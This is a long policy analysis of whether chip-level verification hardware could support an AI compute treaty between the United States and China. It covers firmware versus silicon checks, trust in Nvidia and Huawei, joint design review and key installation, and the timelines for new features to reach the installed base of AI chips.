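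These obstacles apply to signed firmware as well as new circuits. Baker and colleagues expect flaws especially in complex or changing mechanisms, but say existing mechanisms might still prove secure enough. Present hardware could therefore be good enough for a signed reply to a location challenge, which is relatively simple, but inadequate for a complete record of everything a chip has computed, which would be one of the most complex mechanisms.

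### Repairing a flaw

Software generally fails more easily than fixed circuits, but its publisher can usually fix it. Operating licences like those CNAS describes could force owners to install the fix, unless the flaw let them run their chips without a licence.

Repairs can also fail. Chip companies have issued firmware updates to stop users from switching off secure boot, but Baker and colleagues report that these updates also had exploitable flaws. Code in a boot ROM cannot be repaired, and researchers have found a flaw in Apple's boot ROM.

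As a made-up example, suppose researchers find three serious flaws a year in a software check, and the publisher repairs each within two weeks. Over five years, owners could cheat for about 30 weeks. Now suppose a silicon check has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw that researchers discover after one year, leaving it open for the remaining four. On average, owners could cheat for 0.1 × 208 weeks, or about 21 weeks. The averages are fairly close, but the software fails for two weeks at a time, while the silicon either works throughout or leaves every chip of that design exposed for four years.

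A smuggler may be able to ship many servers in two weeks, but that is too short for a large secret training run that needs thousands of chips for months. Software that can be repaired that quickly is therefore more attractive for treaty verification than one would expect from its frequent failures. But the publisher can start a repair only after learning of the flaw. It will probably learn of a smuggling method that many people use or sell. A state that finds a flaw in its own laboratory has good reason to keep it secret, and could exploit it until someone else finds it. Quick repair is therefore less useful against a state, and the initial strength of the check matters more.

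A state will also choose the easiest way to cheat. Baker and colleagues say that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. If tampering with declared chips carried a 95% risk of discovery and running a hidden data centre carried a 40% risk, a state would build the hidden data centre. Better circuits in the declared chips would not change its decision. They become decisive only when inspectors and intelligence agencies have made hiding chips about as risky as tampering with declared ones, and the state will not allow enough inspection to make up for weaker circuits.

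Against smugglers and companies, a government can usually make up for weaker technology with prompt investigations, inspections and control over future sales. The main exception is an off-switch that must keep working even when a well-equipped buyer has the chip. CNAS proposed export licences whose permitted destinations would depend on each device's security features. A firmware location check might then be enough for a sale to a low-risk country, while a sale to China would require much stronger hardware.

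## Whether a rival state could believe another country's silicon

Resistance to tampering protects a chip's secrets from its owner, but it doesn't guard against the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it, or whoever installed its keys. Any of them could have set the chip up to sign false reports, and making the chip harder to open would also make this harder to discover.

Nvidia designs its accelerators in the United States, has most of them made in Taiwan, and holds the root certificate behind their attestations. This arrangement works well for Washington when it wants to check whether a chip is still in Malaysia. But if a treaty capped the size of training runs, and Chinese inspectors had to confirm that an American data centre had stayed under the cap, their evidence would come from a company that answers to the government under inspection. That government could order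 Nvidia to keep copies of the keys, sign firmware that undercounts computation, or add a hidden circuit that stops the count on command, and the signature on the report would still be valid.

The same problem arises in reverse with Huawei, which designs the Ascend accelerators used in Chinese data centres. Beijing might accept a total signed with Huawei's keys, but American inspectors would have no more reason to believe it than Chinese inspectors have to believe one signed with Nvidia's.

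Buying chips from the inspecting country may reassure the inspector but worry the owner. If a Chinese data centre ran on Nvidia accelerators, Washington could have some confidence in the chips' reports, but the Chinese owner might fear that someone in America was using them to spy on him or could switch them off.

### Beijing's questions to Nvidia

China officially raised the owner's worry in 2025 over Nvidia's H20, a weakened accelerator sold there under US export rules. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and required it to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting materials. In its statement, which Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives in English, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips.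 It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were already mature. It did not name the experts or describe a specific flaw.

A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, but Geopolitechs notes that it can lead to a formal cybersecurity review. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed such a review in May 2023, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products.

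Nvidia replied the same evening, telling a Chinese newspaper that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control. The following Tuesday it published a longer denial in English and Chinese (Taipei Times, 2025), titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," the company wrote. It called a hard-wired kill switch a permanent flaw beyond the user's control, and contrasted it with optional software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent. Nvidia also wanted the post to persuade American policymakers to drop proposals for such features.

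Nvidia's denial may well be true, but it rests only on the company's word, without design files, test results or an invitation to examine the chips. Even if it was true of the H20 in August 2025, it could not cover firmware that Nvidia might sign later.

Beijing has since gained more reasons for suspicion. In August 2025, DW's *消息人士：美国在AI芯片货物中暗装定位追踪器* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that US authorities had hidden location trackers in shipments of servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips. The trackers suggest that American officials are willing to interfere with AI hardware on its way to a buyer, though they are not evidence of hidden circuits in the chips themselves.

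Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence sends its data to a cloud service run by Nvidia, as TecnoAndroid points out. When the company required some foreign cloud providers to use the tool, Huang called protecting US national security a core priority for Nvidia, according to TechRadar. The Chip Security Act would also require chipmakers to tell the US government about suspected diversion, The Standard reports. All of this should reassure Washington, but it also makes Nvidia less credible in Beijing.

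Fear of backdoors does not explain everything China has done. In August 2025 Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid the H20, most strongly for government and national security work (Bloomberg Government, *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot*, 2025), which fits a real security concern. But when Beijing restricted purchases of the more powerful H200, analysts quoted by DW (2026) thought it was seeking concessions on American technology controls. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s at $27,000 each, so many buyers were evidently willing to risk a backdoor. When Congress moved to put the Chip Security Act and two other bills into the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing objected on trade grounds (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

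A state's motive for rejecting another country's chips matters to treaty designers, because better evidence might overcome a fear of backdoors but would do little to change a bargaining position.

### Publishing the design and checking chips against it

If Nvidia published the full circuit plans of a chip's security module, Chinese engineers could search them for a hidden way to stop the count. OpenTitan and Caliptra, the open designs that flexHEG's supporters hope to use, already allow this kind of review. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect a patient, open process to produce more secure chips than commercial developers do, because commercial developers are rushing to beat competitors.

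Publishing a chip's design doesn't prove that the factory built it. Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy, present on the chip but not connected to the functions it is supposed to protect. The design itself might also contain a weakness too subtle for reviewers to find. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG (a published method of generating random numbers). They suggest making designers justify every choice to the other side, and expect that some states would accept only a new design that both sides had worked on from the start.

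A company can publish the design of a chip it has already sold, but nobody could then fix a flaw in its circuits. A joint design has to be complete before tape-out.

A laboratory has to take a chip apart to find out whether it matches the published plan. Technicians strip away one layer at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. They compare the images with the layout the manufacturer claims to have used, then check that this layout implements the published circuit. Chip companies already use similar methods to investigate faults and patent disputes.

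Scanning a chip's layers is slow and destroys the chip. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues suggest using many copies and going straight to a different layer in each. They also suggest examining only the security module to save time. They still list automatic comparison of a scanned layout with a published design as an open research problem.

The inspectors have to choose the chips themselves, since a dishonest manufacturer would hand over good ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about 1 in every 1,000. If a manufacturer has altered *n* chips and inspectors test each chip with probability *p*, the chance that they test at least one altered chip is

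1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The chance of discovery is less than 10% if 100 chips are altered, 63% if 1,000 are, and more than 99.99% if 10,000 are. Aarne and Petrie would use the most expensive imaging on only some of the sampled chips. If laboratories imaged one in ten of them this way, an alteration that only such imaging could reveal would have less than a 10% chance of discovery even if 1,000 chips were altered. All these figures assume that laboratories recognise the alteration when they see it.

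Sampling works best against a backdoor in the design, because every chip contains it and one careful examination could be enough to find it. It works badly against a few specially altered chips. These would not be enough for a secret training run, but Aarne and Petrie note that a state might need only one to copy a powerful model out of the monitored hardware. They suggest allocating finished chips to customers at random, so that a cheat could not be sure of receiving the altered ones.

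Sampling can be arranged after chips are made. Inspectors could take accelerators from a data centre that is already running, provided the manufacturer disclosed the design and the owner accepted the loss of the chips. Publication and sampling are the easiest remedies to apply to chips already installed.

### Installing keys in front of both sides

A circuit that works exactly as claimed is still no use for verification if somebody kept a copy of its key, and examining the chip under a microscope would not reveal the copy. No foreign government can check what happened to the keys that Nvidia burned into its H100s.

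Two states could instead send delegations to the factory to watch each new chip generate its own key. The delegations would record the public half of the key in registries held by both states and jointly sign a certificate for it. Either state could later be confident that a signature made with a registered key came from one of those chips, as long as nobody had extracted the private half.

The delegations could not tell whether the key was truly random. If the designer had rigged the chip's random-number generator, as some suspect happened with Dual_EC_DRBG, the designer could predict the keys without copying them. As one defence, each delegation could feed in its own secret random number, which the chip would mix with the number it generated. Neither side could then work out the key alone. But laboratories would still need to take sample chips apart to check that the mixing circuit matched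 the published plan.

Supervising the keys doesn't control who can change the firmware. The chip's designer usually has the authority to sign updates, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate problem. They think states would need a way to revoke the designer's signing key. A more direct solution, along the lines O'Gara and colleagues suggest, would be a chip that rejects any update not signed by both states.

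Someone could also swap the chips after the ceremony or make altered ones at night. Aarne and Petrie propose locking the factory's equipment so that it can make only the approved design, keeping a representative of each bloc on site, and shipping everything in tamper-evident packaging. The hidden trackers reported in 2025 are a good reason to use such packaging.

All of this has to be arranged before the chips leave the factory. Nvidia could release firmware that made existing accelerators generate new keys in front of inspectors, but Beijing would have to trust Nvidia's firmware not to leak the keys. A separate security device added to the server later could get its keys at its own joint ceremony.

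### A checking processor that both sides inspect, or one from each

An accelerator is hard for rivals to inspect because it is very complex and full of trade secrets. FlexHEG's guarantee processor, a separate chip that would sit beside the accelerator and monitor it, could be much simpler. Petrie and colleagues want its design to be fully open and its supply chain to be monitored to the satisfaction of everyone who relies on it. If both states had reviewed the design, taken samples apart and watched the keys being installed, each would have good evidence that reports came from a processor running code that state had approved.

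Inspectors would know less about the accelerator behind it. An instruction might not do what the manufacturer's documents describe, or the accelerator might be faster than its published specifications, leaving capacity for secret work. Baker and colleagues suggest checking what the instructions do by rerunning a random sample of the accelerator's small programs on trusted computers. Inspectors could check the accelerator's speed by comparing it with chips they already understand.

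The secure enclosure around both chips is also hard to verify. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a circuit does what it should, but Aarne and Petrie think such proofs are much less suited to physical defences, so the two sides might have to design the enclosure together. The states need to agree on all this before anyone makes the guarantee processors and enclosures, though the accelerators could already be in use.

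If the two sides couldn't agree on one processor, each could make its own. In another of Aarne and Petrie's proposals, an American processor and a Chinese one follow the same specification, and everything entering or leaving the accelerator passes through both. If their outputs differ, for example because one reports 50 units of computing and the other 70, the device locks and no report goes out. A false report would get through only if both processors produced the same false output, so each state would only have to trust its own. Other countries could believe the result if they thought the two sides were not colluding.

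The two sides would still have to trust the mechanism that compares the outputs and the enclosure protecting it. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one enclosure inside another, each made by a different side. They hope the second processor would add little cost, perhaps raising the overhead from 5% to 10%. Any mistake in the specification would also affect both processors.

More seriously, either side could stop the other's accelerators by deliberately making its own processor give a different output. The arrangement protects against false reports by giving each state something close to an off-switch for the other's data centres. A milder version would send an alarm when the outputs differed but let the accelerator keep working. Both processors and the rule for handling mismatches would have to be settled before manufacture.

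### Whether distrust removes the case for silicon

A sceptic could argue that new silicon is pointless for a treaty because Chinese inspectors would have little reason to believe a meter that Nvidia built. China was suspicious of the H20 before any American law required tracking, and Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter. The states could instead send inspectors into each other's data centres. Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of access can often replace technical methods that are not ready.

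But the argument applies equally to software. Anyone who distrusts the silicon also has to distrust a program that relies on the chip's counters and keys, along with whoever can update the program. That leaves inspectors, informants and external devices such as power meters, which also contain chips that somebody has to make.

The argument also assumes that distrust is permanent. China had only Nvidia's assurances about the H20. It might view a chip differently if its engineers had reviewed the design, its officials had watched the keys being installed, and its laboratories had taken the chip apart.

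Advocates of built-in silicon checks reply that joint inspection needs a stable physical object. A chip's circuits stay the same after a laboratory examines them, and other chips of the same design should match, whereas a new firmware release may make earlier findings about the firmware out of date.

That reply is partly right. Software is in some ways easier to inspect than silicon, because inspectors can compare every copy with the approved version, but can take apart only a few chips, since doing so destroys them. Two states could agree on a release, both sign it and treat any other as a violation. But they could not tell from the software alone whether a distant chip was running it. For that they would need boot code and a key that neither side could change. The part that must stay fixed can therefore be quite small, and most of the verification system can be software that both states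 approve and update.

The trusted hardware can also sit outside the accelerator. For the trusted clusters that would rerun parts of a declared job, Baker and colleagues propose that the inspecting state supply and secure the computers while the inspected state controls what information leaves the room. The inspector then has little need to trust the other side's silicon for that part of the work, but still needs accurate data from taps and sensors in the inspected state's data centre.

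Verification circuits that Nvidia adds on its own or to comply with an American law would give Chinese inspectors little they could rely on, however well the circuits work. American inspectors could rely no more on Huawei's. For a treaty, the value of new silicon depends on whether both sides can review the design and supervise the keys, and some of those arrangements have to be made before the chips exist. If permanent inspectors, cameras and power meters prove enough, the states may not need the circuits.

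Hardly anyone has tried the harder steps. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the research problems they listed were receiving little or no work. Governments could begin without a treaty by having an American and a Chinese laboratory each take apart a few chips made to an open design such as OpenTitan, after a third party had secretly altered some of them. The results would show how often each laboratory found the alterations, what the work cost, and whether the two laboratories agreed.

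## How long new silicon takes, and when it must be specified

Two states that want to review a chip's circuits together have to finish before tape-out. How early that is depends on the design time, from writing down a requirement to shipping the first chips that meet it, and on how long those chips then take to make up a useful share of the installed base. Some published estimates cover only the design time, some cover both periods, and others are for hardware added to existing machines, so estimates that seem to conflict may be for different things.

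### From a requirement to a working chip

Nvidia does not publish its engineering timelines. The closest available estimate is in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), which reports that, according to some sources, a major architectural change takes three years from design to rollout. That figure is second-hand and does not separate the stages. Nvidia's product announcement and shipping dates give rough timings for parts of the process.

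Chip design starts with requirements, when the company decides what a feature must do, which attackers it must withstand and how much it may cost. For flexHEG, the proposal to monitor an accelerator with a separate guarantee processor, Petrie and Aarne guess that a tolerable cost increase might be 1–2% ordinarily, 5% if a regulation required it and 20% if senior decision-makers strongly supported it. A government that wants a tamper-proof meter in an accelerator should get it included in the requirements, before engineers allocate the chip's area and power to other features.

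Architects then decide what parts the chip will have and how data will move between them. A meter has to sit on a path that the chip's work must take, and a guarantee processor must be able to read the accelerator's data. Both are hard to add once the data paths are set.

In the circuit design stage, engineers turn the architecture into logic and then into a layout of transistors and wires. Petrie points out that modern chips contain many ready-made blocks from other companies, so adding his small security blocks, which switch off part of a chip if it has no licence, would be standard procedure. A self-contained module for storing keys should be similarly easy to add, but a meter that connects to many parts of the chip would take more work.

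Engineers check the chip throughout the design process, until tape-out. They have to look for ways around the security feature as well as ordinary mistakes. In Petrie's design, an attacker might write a program that used only the parts of the chip that no security block controlled. He therefore recommends auditing the physical layout to make sure that every route for computation or data passes through several security blocks. This audit cannot finish until the layout is complete, and neither could a joint review by two governments.

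Nvidia's announcements suggest how long these early stages last. It first showed the Rubin GPU on its roadmap in June 2024, according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*. Rubin systems were in full production in July 2026 and due to ship that autumn, as Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Swings In Premarket* reported. That is more than two years from announcement to shipment. Nvidia added Feynman, the generation due in 2028, to the roadmap in 2025, about three years ahead. A company can announce a product before its engineers have designed much of it, or long after they began, so these intervals are only rough evidence of design time.

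After tape-out, the factory makes the masks and produces the first samples. Hardwareluxx's *Probleme beim Packaging*, a German report, says that the first samples of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra were apparently expected in 2026, ahead of a planned launch in 2027. That suggests roughly a year between samples and sale, although the exact months are not public. If the whole process takes three years, about two are left for the work from requirements to first samples.

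Security testers can first attack the real chip when the samples arrive. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on firmware protection, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and then briefly disturbs the voltage just as the chip checks the signature. A chip without the right defences may accept the attacker's firmware. If the fix requires changing the circuits, the company has to alter the masks and wait for another set of samples. A schedule with no time for such a correction can therefore be met only if the new security feature works first time.

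Volume production can then grow quickly. In March 2025, Nvidia planned to launch its B300 accelerator in the second half of that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*. By January 2026, the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10%, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A feature in Nvidia's leading product could therefore reach most of the company's new sales within months of launch.

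A chip that Nvidia has sold still has to reach a data centre with enough power and cooling to run it. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from the research institute Epoch AI, allows for a gap between a chip's sale and its availability to users, but does not estimate its length. For verification, the time new silicon takes should be counted until the chip is working.

### Why yearly launches do not mean yearly designs

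Nvidia plans a new product every year: Rubin in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. Even if each design takes three years, the company can keep this pace by working on about three at once, each at a different stage. Chips begun in 2025, 2026 and 2027, for example, could launch in 2028, 2029 and 2030.

In March 2025, Nvidia had only just brought the B200 into full production and had the B300 due later that year, but Tom's Hardware reported that the company was already helping its partners plan for Rubin and Rubin Ultra.

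A government that asks for new circuits cannot assume that next year's chip will have them, because that chip may already exist as samples. If design takes three years, a feature specified in December 2026 would first ship around the end of 2029, after Feynman's planned launch. If design takes two years, the feature might just reach a product launched at the end of 2028.

Not every launch offers a chance to change the circuits, because a new product can reuse finished chips. According to Hardwareluxx, the original Rubin Ultra would have doubled Rubin's performance by putting four of Rubin's compute chips in each package instead of two. If Nvidia introduced new compute circuits only with Rubin and Feynman, a feature that missed Rubin might have to wait two years for Feynman.

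Problems can also arise after the silicon is finished. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry analysis firm, reported in June 2026 that Nvidia had cancelled the four-chip version of Rubin Ultra. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, attributes the reported decision to manufacturing concerns. The suspected cause is warping. Hardwareluxx explains that a package that bends by even a few thousandths of a millimetre can lose contact with the connections beneath it.

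A week later, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber, the server rack that was supposed to connect 144 Rubin Ultra packages, had slipped from 2027 to 2028 because a large circuit board joining the modules was difficult to make. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, adds that Nvidia had also dropped a stopgap rack after customers objected to it. Nvidia has not confirmed the delay. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, quotes its response that "our roadmap is intact", which did not address Kyber.

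If the reports are right, a single circuit board can delay a system by a year even when the chips are ready. Verification hardware placed around the accelerator, such as a secure enclosure or a new network card, avoids the wait for tape-out, but it still has to fit into a crowded, hot and complicated machine that its manufacturer may still be redesigning.

### What can still change at each stage

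Some parts of a verification system must be decided years before anyone uses them, while others can be left until the chip is running. The table lists the latest point at which each part can be decided.

| Part | Before tape-out | After tape-out, before sale | In a working data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Designers can change them, at rising cost. | A change needs new masks and new samples. | Nobody can change them. |
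| Boot code | Engineers can rewrite it. | A change needs new masks. | Nobody can change it. |
| Fused keys | Designers decide how many fuses there are and who may write to them. | The factory can give every chip a different key. | A blown fuse is permanent. Spare fuses can take new data if the design allows it. |
| Firmware | Engineers can rewrite it. | Engineers can rewrite it. | The manufacturer can sign a new release, but somebody has to install it. |
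| Board | Engineers can redesign it. | Engineers can redesign it around the finished chip. | Technicians can add or replace cards. |
| Enclosure | Designers can leave room for it. | The manufacturer can fit one around a chip or server. | Technicians can fit one if it lets out enough heat. |

A key's place in the table depends on how the designers store it. If they wire a public key into the circuits, as Petrie prefers, the parties must agree on it before tape-out. The key can instead be written after manufacture into antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently. This would give states more time to agree on whose keys to include, but they would have to supervise the writing.

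A company can also build in a way to change keys after delivery. Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon told Semiconductor Engineering that his company inserts a key at the factory to protect each device in the supply chain. The customer then gets a digital certificate online that lets it take over the root of trust and load its own keys and policies. Infineon's devices are far simpler than an Nvidia GPU, but an accelerator could use a similar handover to let a treaty body install its keys years after tape-out. The accelerator's designers would still have to decide on the handover before tape-out and make sure the chip's owner couldn't use it to install its own keys.

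If a chip's rules are in its firmware, as CNAS proposed, a government can wait much longer to set them than to specify the circuits. Petrie and colleagues would also make the interval between compulsory firmware updates adjustable, so that the parties could shorten it in a crisis. But later firmware cannot read a meter that was not built into the chip.

Nvidia's own security features have also depended on new hardware generations. According to Scher and Thiergart, the H100 had confidential computing for a single chip. Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that Nvidia's confidential computing still did not cover work spread across several GPUs, and that the company had suggested it would add this in the next generation. Customers were asking for this protection, and Nvidia had a commercial reason to provide it.

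### How a feature spreads through the installed base

Suppose that from a certain day every new accelerator has the feature. Let the world's total AI computing power on that day be *C*, all of it in chips without the feature. If the total grows by a factor *g* each year, it reaches *C* × *g*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. If nobody retires any chips, the old ones still provide *C*, and everything else has the feature. The share with the feature is therefore

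(*C* × *g*<sup>*t*</sup> − *C*) / (*C* × *g*<sup>*t*</sup>) = 1 − *g*<sup>−*t*</sup>

The result depends heavily on *g*, for which Epoch AI has published several values. An older dataset, from when the Hopper generation made up 77% of Nvidia's total, shows computing power from Nvidia chips growing about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Epoch AI estimates growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 across all the major designers.

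More recent figures fall between the two. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter had grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. A November headline in Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives the growth of computing capacity over a year as 2.6 times. The October figure measures additions rather than the total, but if additions keep growing at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at that rate too. Because additions grew faster in 2023, the total should for now be growing slightly faster than 2.5 times a year, which fits the November figure. A reasonable current estimate of *g* is therefore 2.5.

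The table gives the share of computing power with the feature at four growth rates. The lowest rate is a guess at what growth might be in a severe slowdown.

| Yearly growth, *g* | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 70% | 91% | 97% | 1.3 years |
| 2.5 | 60% | 84% | 94% | 1.8 years |
| 2.3 | 57% | 81% | 92% | 1.9 years |
| 1.3 | 23% | 41% | 54% | 6.1 years |

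At present rates, then, a new chip takes less time to spread than to design. That may change if growth in computing power slows. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown since 2024, though it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks that speeding up the production of computing power would require dramatic economic changes. Petrie and Aarne doubt that the growth can continue past 2030, because the chips would begin to need a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

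A treaty limiting the production of AI chips could itself cause a slowdown. It would push *g* towards 1, and the feature would almost stop spreading unless states also replaced old chips. The feature would therefore have to be widespread before such a treaty took effect.

Epoch AI also finds that older generations tend to fall below half of Nvidia's cumulative computing power about four years after their introduction. At a growth rate of 2.3, the formula gives new chips half of the total in ten months. The two figures are compatible because Epoch AI's four years start at the launch of the older generation, which stays on sale for years, while the formula's ten months start on the day when every new chip has the feature.

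That condition is generous. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia chips provide a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's chips provide much of the rest. If only Nvidia adopted the feature and kept 60% of new sales, then after two years of growth at 2.5 times a year, the share of computing power with the feature would be 0.6 × 84%, or about 50%, and it could never exceed 60%.

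The share also differs widely between countries. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. New American chips could raise the global share above 80% even if hardly any Chinese data centre had the feature. For a treaty between the two countries, each side's share has to be calculated separately, using its own growth rate and manufacturers.

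Inspectors count chips, and the feature spreads more slowly by number of chips than by computing power because new chips are more powerful than old ones. Epoch AI found, for example, that Broadcom's shipments of the AI chips it makes with Google rose by about 65% in number from the second to the third quarter of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. Chips with the feature could therefore supply most of a data centre's computing power while most of its machines still lacked the feature.

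### The old chips that remain

Under the formula, old chips make up a falling share of computing power, but their number stays the same. The world's AI computing power passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s in January 2026. If every chip sold after that carried a verification feature, and total computing power kept growing 2.5 times a year, the older chips would provide only 16% of the total by January 2028. They would still equal 15 million H100s, enough for 1,500 secret clusters of 10,000 each.

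If the feature is delayed until January 2028, the number of H100-equivalents without it will rise to about 94 million. Their share two years later will still be 16%, so a government that tracks only the share will not notice the increase.

How much the old chips matter depends on what the treaty limits. Petrie and Aarne treat an old generation as harmless once it is no longer useful for developing the most advanced models. That makes sense if the danger always comes from the largest training run in the world, but less sense if it comes from any model above a fixed level of ability. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. Chips too old to train the most advanced models could therefore still train one that was among the most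 advanced when the states signed.

The states would have to find and count those chips, then inspect, modify or scrap them. One of the cheaper modifications is to restrict their network connections. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to anything outside it. Each group could answer users' questions but not efficiently exchange the intermediate results of a large training run with other groups. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing equipment would be enough, provided inspectors could enter the data centre and monitor the machines.

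Scrapping old chips that lack the feature raises the share of working chips that have it, but owners may falsely claim to have scrapped them. Even honest owners will keep old chips for a long time. Epoch AI, for example, assumes that the chips OpenAI rents stay in its fleet for several years while the fleet grows.

### The published estimates, and what each one counts

Scher and Thiergart think that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take 1 to 3 years. They estimate that making new chips with stronger security would take 2 to 5 years, "including the time it takes to saturate the compute stock". They wrote their report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, but the views are their own.

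They have low confidence in most of their estimates and call their assumptions very optimistic. They assume that political will is comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the work of thousands of people is easy to organise. Their estimates therefore mainly cover the time needed for technical research and, where new chips are necessary, for those chips to spread.

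The lower figure for new chips, two years, looks too short. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a feature needs about 21 months to reach 80% of it, which would leave three months to design, test and manufacture the chip. Scher and Thiergart allow at least two years to develop and test a different new product, chips that can run finished models but cannot train new ones, and more time for mass production. A two-year total is plausible only if the security design is nearly finished at the start, or if governments take old chips out of use instead of waiting for new ones to outnumber them. The five-year figure leaves a little over three years for design, which is close to the second-hand figure for Nvidia.

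Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding circuits to all the leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before chips without the circuits no longer matter for frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturers begin work in earnest.

Petrie and Aarne's estimate differs from Scher and Thiergart's partly in how far the new chips have to spread. If total computing power grows 2.3-fold a year, chips with the feature would make up 89% of it after 2.7 years and 96% after 3.9 years. A government that needed only 80% would reach its target about a year before Petrie and Aarne's lower figure. Their one-year minimum for design is also doubtful, because if samples arrive about a year before sale, a circuit not yet designed at that point would be too late to include in the chip.

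Two other estimates leave out the time new chips take to replace older ones. CNAS estimated 18 months to four years for the technical work of hardening chips, and Petrie's 2024 paper on firmware licences expected hardware versions in two to four years. Both need a year or more added to be comparable with the 2 to 5 years above.

For hardware added to existing machines, Scher and Thiergart estimate 1 to 3 years in their text, but their table of mechanisms lists 2 to 5 years for flexHEG, even though it describes a version that inspectors could retrofit. They also think that developers could design and test one particular version in less than two years, excluding installation. The difference between the first two estimates gives a fair idea of how uncertain the timing is.

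The pace of retrofits depends on how fast technicians can reach the machines, not on the installed-base formula. If a million servers each took two hours to modify, the job would take two million hours, or a year's work for about 1,000 people, not counting travel or server downtime. Manufacturing the parts and getting access to the buildings would probably take longer.

The parts must also fit existing servers. Petrie and Aarne note that the trays in one of Nvidia's current server racks have eight slots for storage drives, some of which may be empty and could hold a guarantee processor. Nvidia lets such a device read an accelerator's memory directly, but confidential computing currently blocks that access, so the two protections would conflict until Nvidia changed one of them. Another option is to replace the server's management controller.

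Petrie and Aarne favoured retrofits partly because of timing. They wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, because companies plan to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030 and may still be developing AI in them afterwards. They estimated that integrated circuits could not have displaced older accelerators before the end of 2028, even if manufacturers had begun in April 2025.

Estimates of how long a location check will take depend heavily on how strong the check must be. Scher and Thiergart estimated that timed pings would take 2 to 4 years, though they thought new hardware might not be necessary. Their estimate was for a check that a state would find hard to defeat. Nvidia went from showing its monitoring software privately to requiring it of some customers in about a year, but it has not shown that its own check meets that standard.

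### Working back from a treaty date

Suppose a treaty takes effect on 1 January 2032 and relies on a new circuit in 80% of the world's AI computing power. The fast case uses the current growth rate of 2.5 and the shorter of Petrie's 2024 estimates for hardware, which is two years. The slow case uses a growth rate of 1.3 and his longer estimate of four years. In both cases, the time between a chip's shipment and its first use is an assumption.

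| Working backwards | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty takes effect | January 2032 | January 2032 |
| Time to spread to 80% | 1.8 years | 6.1 years |
| First chips in use by | April 2030 | November 2025 |
| Shipment to first use | 3 months | 6 months |
| First chips shipped by | January 2030 | May 2025 |
| Specification to shipment | 2 years | 4 years |
| Latest date for the specification | January 2028 | May 2021 |

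Governments have about a year from December 2026 to settle the requirement in the fast case, but are already more than five years too late in the slow case. If they settled it in January 2027, about 92% of computing power would have the feature by the treaty date in the fast case, and 12% in the slow case.

The deadline depends more on how fast computing power grows than on how fast designers work. It would have been September 2025 with slow design and fast growth, and August 2023 with fast design and slow growth. A chip company can shorten the design by working harder, but how quickly the new chips spread depends on how much the world spends on data centres. A government that expected growth to slow sharply would have good reason to get its feature into chips while companies were still buying many of them.

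Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 2 to 5 years for new chips already includes the time they take to spread, so subtracting it from the treaty date gives a latest starting date between January 2027 and January 2030. Also subtracting the 1.8 years from the table would count the spread twice and move the deadline almost two years too early. Petrie and Aarne's total includes the spread too, and gives a latest starting date between February 2024 and April 2028.

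None of these schedules includes time for diplomacy. If the United States and China had to agree on the circuit, review the layout and decide who would hold the keys, they would have to do much of that work before the specification date and the rest before tape-out. A serious fault in the first samples would delay shipment again.

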